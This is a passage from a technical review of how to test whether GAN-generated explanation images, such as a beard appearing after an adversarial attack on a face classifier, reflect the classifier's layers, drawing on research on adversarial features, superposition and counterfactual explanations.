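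The review also uses a control that gives the generator no signal. For explanation images, one could pair each photograph with the representation of another chosen at random, so that any remaining likeness to the photograph cannot come from the layer. According to the review, researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by generating many pictures and keeping the best. Anyone using a diffusion model should therefore fix the number of samples in advance and show all of them.

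*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) tested the generators separately from the rest of the method. The text-guided generators produced plausible pictures with similar content but did not recover the original images, so better brain data alone would not have made the reconstructions accurate.

### Objects the generator cannot draw

Mode dropping is a GAN's failure to produce some part of its training data. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied it in generators of churches and bedrooms, some trained with progressive GAN, the procedure InterpretGAN uses. They used a separate network to assign every pixel to one of 336 object classes, and compared the results for 10,000 generated scenes and 10,000 photographs. The church generator produced too few people, cars and fences. For bedrooms, the distance between the object statistics of generated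 and real images was 85.2 for progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, a later design. Two random samples of real photographs differed by 5.57 on the same measure.

Bau and colleagues then took individual photographs and searched for the most similar picture that the generator's later layers could produce. The same search recovered the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, so any difference between a photograph and its closest match was probably due to the generator, not the search. The generator left some objects out entirely instead of blurring or distorting them, and the rest of the scene looked normal. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

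The woman's hat that InterpretGAN turns into hair could be a substitution of the same kind. One can check by counting hats in the photographs and in the explanation images from each layer. If hats are rarer in the explanation images, one can search for a representation from which the generator draws this woman with her hat. If the search fails, the generator probably cannot draw the hat, and its disappearance gives no information about the layer. If the search succeeds, the layer may have lost the hat, or the generator may not have learned which representations correspond to hats.

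### Probes for missing features

A linear probe can show whether the hat is still in the layer. It is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in $l$ and turns it into a probability:

$$p(\text{hat} \mid l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top l + b)}}$$

One fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on photographs labeled for hats, then tests the probe on other photographs. If 5% of people wear hats, a probe that always outputs "no hat" is right 95% of the time. The better measure is the average of the probe's accuracy on people with hats and its accuracy on people without, which is 50% in this case.

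High accuracy means that $l$ still encodes the hat, even if the explanation image shows hair. Low accuracy is less conclusive, because the layer may encode the hat in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

A successful probe does not show that the classifier uses the hat. To test that, one can move $l$ to the point where the probe is undecided and pass the result through the remaining layers:

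$$l' = l - \frac{w^\top l + b}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

If the gender label and its confidence stay the same, the classifier probably does not depend on the hat, at least in the form that the probe detects.

Beards occur almost only on men, so a beard probe trained on everyone may learn to recognise gender instead. Training it only on men, with and without beards, avoids this. One can then apply the probe to the woman's representation before and after the attack. Like the generator, the probe was trained only on clean photographs, so its output is less reliable if the attacked representation is unusual.

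### Hidden patterns and feature visualisation

InterpretGAN's generators learn to produce images that the classifier under study labels correctly, so that classifier's labels are weak evidence of what the images show. If an image shows a man, an independent classifier should also label it "male". The second classifier should have a different architecture, because adversarial patterns sometimes work on several similar networks. An adversarially trained classifier or a group of human viewers would provide an even better check.

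An image can also get the right label by an unusual route through the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found this in feature visualisation, which creates an image that makes one unit respond as strongly as possible. They used Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and visualised the units of its last layer, each of which stands for a class. They then compared the activations that these images and natural photographs produced in every layer, using the rank correlation $\rho$:

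$$s = \frac{\rho(\text{photograph, visualisation}) - \rho(\text{photographs of different classes})}{\rho(\text{photographs of one class}) - \rho(\text{photographs of different classes})}$$

The photograph and the visualisation in the first term belong to the same class. A score of 1 means that their activations are as similar as those of two photographs of that class. A score of 0 means that their activations are no more similar than those of photographs of unrelated things, such as a cat and a pizza. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

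Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while it classifies photographs almost as before. They proved that knowing which input an unknown function responds to most strongly is little help in predicting its responses to other inputs. This proof does not apply to InterpretGAN, which starts from the representation of an actual photograph rather than searching for a maximum.

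The comparison of activations used by Geirhos and colleagues does carry over. At every layer, one would compare the activations for the explanation image of the attacked woman with those for photographs of men and of women. If the image shows a man, its activations should resemble those for the men as soon as the layers begin to separate the two groups. If it contains a hidden pattern, they should first resemble those for the women and move towards those for the men only later, as happens with an attacked photograph. InterpretGAN's images would probably do better on this test than feature visualisations, since a discriminator has made them look like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues stress that failing such a check is evidence against a method, but passing it does not prove the method trustworthy.

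### Controls

The simplest control is random noise. For the face classifier, one would raise or lower every pixel value at random by 2/255, the limit of the attack. Such noise usually moves the later layers much less than an attack does, so a stricter control moves the layer by the same distance as the attack. In early layers, the results of Onoo and colleagues suggest that a random direction would be too easy a test. It is better to move the woman's representation towards that of another woman, $l_B$:

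$$l_{control} = l + \frac{\|l^* - l\|}{\|l_B - l\|}\,(l_B - l)$$

If the generator now draws a beard, it probably does so for many shifts of this size, so we learn little about the attack from the beard.

Another control replaces the trained classifier with an untrained network that has the same layers but random weights. A new generator learns from the untrained layers, while the trained classifier still supplies the labels for the interpretability term. The original attacked photograph then goes through the untrained network and the new generator. The attack exploits the trained weights, so it should have little effect on the untrained network. If the beard still appears, it does not depend on what the classifier learned.

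In a related comparison using a satellite picture of the Earth, Bordes and colleagues show images generated from an untrained ResNet-50 next to images from trained ones, but they do not include the untrained network in their ranking of fidelity.

The last control is to train several generators on the same layer from different random starting weights. InterpretGAN's objective leaves much about the faces undetermined, so details that change from one generator to the next probably do not come from the layer. Details that all the generators share may not come from the layer either, because the generators learn from the same photographs and may pick up the same correlations.

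### One image through the tests

Suppose the generator for block 3 draws a beard for the attacked photograph of a woman but not for the clean one. The table gives hypothetical numbers for two cases. The beard comes from the layer in case A and from the generator in case B.

| Test | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clean test photographs that lie closer to their neighbours than the attacked one does | 81% | 100% |
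| Round-trip error for the clean photograph | 30% | 30% |
| Round-trip error for the attacked photograph | 34% | 85% |
| Cosine between the change in the layer and the change in the images | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Share of beardless men whose explanation images have a beard | 4% | 61% |
| Probability of "male" from an independent classifier | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Probability of a beard from the probe, before and after the attack | 0.05 and 0.88 | 0.05 and 0.09 |
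| Beards after equal shifts towards 20 other women | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Beards from three generators with different starting weights | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

In case A, we can reasonably conclude that the attacked layer encodes something like a beard by block 3. This does not show that the later layers use it to determine the label, but one could test that by removing the probe's direction from $l^*$.

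In case B, the attack has moved the layer's activations into a region the generator was not trained on, and the probe finds no beard in them. The generator draws a typical man with a beard, but it also adds beards to most beardless men, so the beard is not evidence of what the attack changed. The independent classifier does not reveal the problem because the picture does show a man, so someone who checked only the labels would accept both images.

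Real results would seldom be so consistent. If the distance to clean representations were unusual but everything else matched case A, the beard would still be fairly credible, because an unusual input makes an error more likely but doesn't show that one occurred. If the generator often gave beards to beardless men and the probe found no beard, those two results would be enough to reject the beard, whatever the round-trip error.

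One image can also pass or fail by chance, so these tests should cover a few hundred attacked photographs. Most of the tests need only the existing networks and a probe that is quick to train. Extra generators take far longer to train, so it makes sense to train them last and only for the layers where a change first appears.

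## Whether adversarial perturbations are semantic changes

Suppose the tests confirm that the attacked photograph of the woman produces something like a beard in the latent representation. A viewer of the explanation image may then assume that the attack drew a faint beard in the pixels, or that the beard is the reason for the label "male", but each of these claims needs evidence beyond these tests.

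| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The perturbation contains a semantic feature, such as a faint beard | People can recognise the feature in the pattern of changed pixels |
| The attacked latent representation resembles that of a natural photograph with a beard | It lies close to the representations of bearded faces in every respect, not only in the direction that a beard probe measures |
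| The beard causes the wrong label | The label changes when one adds or removes the beard and nothing else |

Each claim can be true without the others. A layer might respond to static as it would to a beard, or it might encode a beard while the label depends on the jaw. The explanation images of attacked faces and digits are evidence only about the latent representation.

### Visible patterns in averaged perturbations

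A single perturbation looks like static. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that it contains recognisable features that are hard to see because a network's gradient is noisy and each network has learned only some of the features that identify an object. Averaging the perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise and combine the partial features.

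They attacked 270 ImageNet networks with 200 photographs, ten from each of 20 classes. Each network received ten copies of every photograph with slightly different random noise, so the final pattern is the average of 2,700 perturbations:

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{270 \cdot 10}\sum_{i=1}^{270}\sum_{j=1}^{10} V_i(x + N_{ij})$$

Here $V_i$ is the perturbation for network $i$ and $N_{ij}$ is the noise in copy $j$.

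The averaged patterns show recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a shark for a photograph of a shark. People who saw only the patterns picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. Twelve people judged each pattern, and the 80.7% figure leaves out the best and worst performers in each group. A VGG-16 that had not contributed to the averages recognised 56.0% of the same patterns, but only 5.5% of the perturbations from a single network.

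The patterns also work as attacks. With changes of 0.02 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, they lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Applying only the part inside the object's outline lowered it to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. Applying only the background part lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though the background covered more of the picture.

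Most of these patterns are negatives of the object already in the photograph, so they weaken its features and add nothing new. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect and find it mainly in untargeted attacks. New features did appear when they aimed an attack at a chosen class. A hen got a larger and redder crest when the target was "cock", and a Siamese cat got orange fur and clearer stripes when the target was "tiger". They chose closely related classes because networks turn an object into an unrelated one, such as a car into a snake, in many different ways, which cancel out in the average. For a classifier with only two labels, every untargeted attack is also aimed at the other label, so an averaged perturbation of the woman's photograph might show weakened female features, a faint beard or both.

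Averaging keeps what the networks have in common and removes what is specific to each. An attack on one classifier may depend mostly on what is specific to it, so a visible shark in the average does not show that the shark fooled any single network. The comparison of object and background has a similar weakness. Menn and colleagues counted everything inside the object's outline as a human-identifiable feature, but a network that relies on the object would be more sensitive to any pattern there, including static.

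### Features that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers rely on patterns that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

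$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[y\,\phi(x)\right] \geq \rho > 0}_{\text{useful}}, \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0}_{\text{robust}}$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. For example, a fine skin texture might have an average agreement of 0.3 with the label. If an attacker can shift $\phi$ by 0.5 in either direction, the agreement falls to −0.2 and the texture points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not.

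Their main experiment tests whether perturbations contain such features:

1. Take each training image of CIFAR10 and choose a target class for it.
2. Perturb the image slightly so that a standard classifier gives it the target class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class. A picture that a person sees as a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

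With random target classes, the new classifier got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It could not have learned much from the visible objects, because a dog was equally likely to have any label. In a second version, the original class determined the target, so all dogs received the same wrong label. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was still 43.7%, although a classifier that learned from the visible objects would have done worse than chance.

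The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to identify classes in real photographs. People may still be able to see these patterns. Menn and colleagues partly attribute the result to the recognisable features they found, and training on thousands of perturbed images may bring out a faint pattern much as averaging does. The same pattern can also fit both accounts. A crest too faint to see in one perturbation is human-identifiable once averaging reveals it, and it is also a non-robust feature if a small perturbation can reverse it.

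Ilyas and colleagues conclude that we cannot expect explanations to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as models rely on non-robust features. In their view, a prior that makes an explanation look natural hides some of what the model uses. InterpretGAN's discriminator is such a prior, so if the attack changed a skin texture that the classifier associates with men, the generator might draw a beard instead of that texture.

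### Perturbations that affect only one network

Some adversarial examples may use no feature of the data at all. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. To identify them, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average the copies' outputs, written $\tilde{f}$. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar features, so a perturbation that changes a feature should affect the copies too. The measure is

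$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde{f}(x),\, \tilde{f}(x+\delta)\right)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between clean images of the two classes}}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of label probabilities. A value of 1 means that the attack changes the copies' output as much as a switch to a clean image of the other class would. A value near 0 means that the copies hardly respond. For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training on CIFAR10, the results depended strongly on the limit of the PGD attack:

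| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with $JS_\Delta$ below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, close to chance, when they made perturbations that fooled the attacked network but not the copies. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label in 85.7% of cases with these perturbations, compared with 4.5% for ordinary PGD attacks.

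The attack on the woman's photograph had a limit of 2/255, a range in which bugs were common on CIFAR10. The face photographs have more pixels for the attacker to change, so the share of bugs may be lower. One could find out by training a few more gender classifiers and giving them the attacked photograph. If they all confidently label it female, the perturbation probably contains nothing typical of men, and the beard appears only because of how one classifier and its generator respond. This test would also count a real feature as a bug if only the attacked network had learned it.

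### Interference between features

A more recent explanation starts from how a layer stores its features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction, so that

$$l \approx \sum_i a_i v_i$$

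where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. If a network stores more features than that, which researchers call superposition, some directions must overlap. Projecting $l$ onto the direction of feature $j$ then gives

$$v_j^\top l = a_j + \underbrace{\sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i}_{\text{interference}}$$

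A natural photograph activates few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can search for a combination of features whose interference adds up. Suppose the direction for beards overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features. Raising each of those features by 0.05 raises the beard reading by $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, even though no beard is present and each feature contributes only 0.005. A slight increase in 100 unrelated features would probably look like static in the pixels.

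Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions (superposition) and became easier to attack. However, vulnerability dipped when pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues used a small network that computes class scores as $z = W_d W_e x$. $W_e$ compresses the input, and row $w_c$ of $W_d$ reads out class $c$. A perturbation changes the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ by $(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e\, \delta$. For a perturbation of fixed length, this is largest when

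$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The perturbations PGD found nearly matched this direction, with a cosine of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is unsurprising because the direction is the gradient of the lead, and PGD follows gradients. The more informative result is that all 1,000 attacks failed when the class directions no longer had to overlap because the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes.

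They then inserted a narrow layer before the class scores of vision transformers trained on CIFAR10. When this layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes that were neither its source nor its target, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that made the network label a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered it for "horse". With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16.

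The networks remained easy to attack, however. With ten dimensions instead of two, accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under a PGD attack of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Overlap in this layer therefore seems to affect the form of an attack more than its chance of success. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

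### Counting features in larger networks

The features of a large network are not known in advance. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on a ResNet-18 and measured the average number of active features at each stage.

| Stage | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
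|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly triples the number at the last stage, which is expected if it activates many features at once. But an autoencoder might need more features to describe any unusual input, whether or not the features interfere. Gorton and Lewis also found that autoencoders reconstruct the layers of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. It could also mean that these networks respond to less detail in the image. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in the ResNet-18 directly, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

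Stevinson and colleagues studied CLIP's image encoder with existing autoencoders, which express the 768 numbers at each layer through a dictionary of 49,152 features. To check first whether the autoencoders work on attacked images, they replaced one layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network on it. For photographs that CLIP had classified correctly, accuracy stayed at 99% with the replacement at layer 2, 5 or 8, and fell to 86% at layer 11. For the attacked versions, all of which CLIP had misclassified, accuracy rose to only 1% or 2% at layers 2, 5 and 8, and to 11% at layer 11.

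The reconstruction thus preserves most of the attack's effect on the label. But an active feature may still mean something different in an attacked image than in a clean one, because the autoencoder, like a generator, might represent an unfamiliar pattern as a combination of familiar features. Stevinson and colleagues compared the active features of 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images layer by layer, and present the comparisons as exploratory.

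### What a generator would draw

If attacks exploit interference, a generator trained on natural photographs could draw a beard even though the perturbation contains none. In its training data, a high beard reading nearly always came from an actual beard, so training would not have taught it to distinguish a reading of 0.5 caused by light stubble from the same reading caused by 100 slightly raised features. The image would then correctly show what the later layers respond to, but it would mislead readers about the pixels and the rest of the latent representation.

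Stevinson and colleagues expect such attacks to produce inputs that activate features in combinations that natural data does not. An attacked image's representation would then match a bearded face's in one direction but differ in many others. This could also help explain why inversions of attacked images in the FDA experiments still showed the original scene, since many of the original image's features may remain active.

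The difference between an apparent and an actual beard may shrink with depth. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference accumulates because each layer passes its unwanted activations to the next. A later layer whose input falsely signals a beard may combine that signal with other signs of a male face and produce much the same output as it would for a real man. This would fit the gradual change in InterpretGAN's images, although the large feature count at the last stage of the ResNet-18 suggests that representations of attacked images can remain unusual even there.

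Sparse autoencoders trained on each block of the face classifier could test this. At the block where the beard appears, one would compare the beard feature and all other active features in the attacked image of the woman with those in images of real bearded men. If the attacked representation resembles a natural one, it should have about as many active features as the men's. If it has two or three times as many, most of the change is missing from the explanation image.

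### Making a change semantic

A counterfactual explanation has the same aim as an adversarial attack, but people must also be able to see and understand the change. Attacking an adversarially trained classifier often produces such changes, but they explain that classifier rather than the original one.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, keep the original classifier and place a diffusion model in front of it. The filter $F_\tau$ adds a moderate amount of noise to the image and then removes it with the diffusion model. An attack searches for an image $x'$ that receives the target label $y'$ after filtering and stays close to the original:

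$$\min_{x'} \; L\left(f(F_\tau(x')),\, y'\right) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x)$$

Here $d$ is a distance between images. The added noise masks a faint adversarial pattern, and the diffusion model is unlikely to restore it. PGD can therefore lower the loss only through changes that remain after filtering, such as a raised corner of the mouth. The filter has to be part of the search, because applying it to a finished PGD attack would probably just remove most of the perturbation.

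The filter may also alter things that do not matter to the classifier, such as hair. In a second step, Jeanneret and colleagues mark the regions that changed most and run the diffusion model again, keeping everything else as it was in the original. On CelebA, more than 99% of the edited faces received the target label, for both smiling and age. For three pairs of ImageNet classes, the success rate ranged from 47% to 97%.

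They also tested two findings on real people. Many edits from "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed a person with and without a frown, and the frown changed the label from young to old. Other edits suggested that the classifier treats high cheekbones as part of a smile. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident. These are only a few photographs, but they show that an edit can reveal a feature the classifier responds to.

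Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, instead use the classifier's gradient to steer the diffusion model as it generates the edited picture. An ordinary classifier's gradient can lead to trivial changes that raise the target class's score without showing anything recognisable, so they use the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier, restricted to directions close to the ordinary classifier's gradient. This makes the edits meaningful, but also partly dependent on a second classifier.

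Both methods search for a new change under conditions that an ordinary attack does not have to meet. If Jeanneret and colleagues' method turned "female" into "male" by adding a beard, that would show that the face classifier responds to beards, but PGD could still have used something else on the same photograph. Comparing the two changes inside the classifier would be more informative. If the visible edit and the PGD attack move the latent representation in nearly the same direction at some layer, the attack's effect there resembles that of a real beard. If the directions have little in common, the two changes produce the same label through different changes in the representation.

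### Adding and removing only the beard

To find out whether the beard causes the error, one can change it in the latent representation, as in the probe test for hats, and leave the rest alone. Stevinson and colleagues mention earlier work in which moving a representation along a feature's direction changed a network's output. For the face classifier, one could take the average representation of bearded men at a given layer, subtract that of beardless men and scale the result to length 1. As with the beard probe, using only men helps to keep gender out of this direction, $v$. The attack's effect on the layer then splits into a beard part and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

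$$l^* - l = s\,v + r, \qquad s = v^\top(l^* - l)$$

Passing $l + s\,v$ through the remaining layers shows the effect of the beard alone, and passing $l^* - s\,v$ shows the effect of the attack without the beard. The table gives made-up probabilities of "male" for two cases.

| Input to the remaining layers | The beard causes the error | Something else causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, $l$ | 0.04 | 0.04 |
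| Attacked, $l^*$ | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Clean plus the beard, $l + s\,v$ | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Attacked without the beard, $l^* - s\,v$ | 0.08 | 0.96 |

Results may be mixed. If both modified representations lead to "male", the beard is sufficient for the error but not necessary. If neither does, the error depends on the beard combined with other changes. Shifting the representation by the same distance in the direction of an unrelated feature, such as glasses, would show how easily the label changes in general. Repeating the procedure for hair at every layer would show whether the features that appear first in the explanation images are the ones that matter for the label.

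Superposition makes the results harder to interpret. If the beard direction overlaps with the square-jaw direction, subtracting the beard also lowers the jaw reading, which may be why the label changes. One can avoid this problem by editing a beard onto the clean photograph of the woman, as visible as the one in the explanation image, and running the classifier on the result. If the label is still "female", a beard alone is not enough to explain the error.
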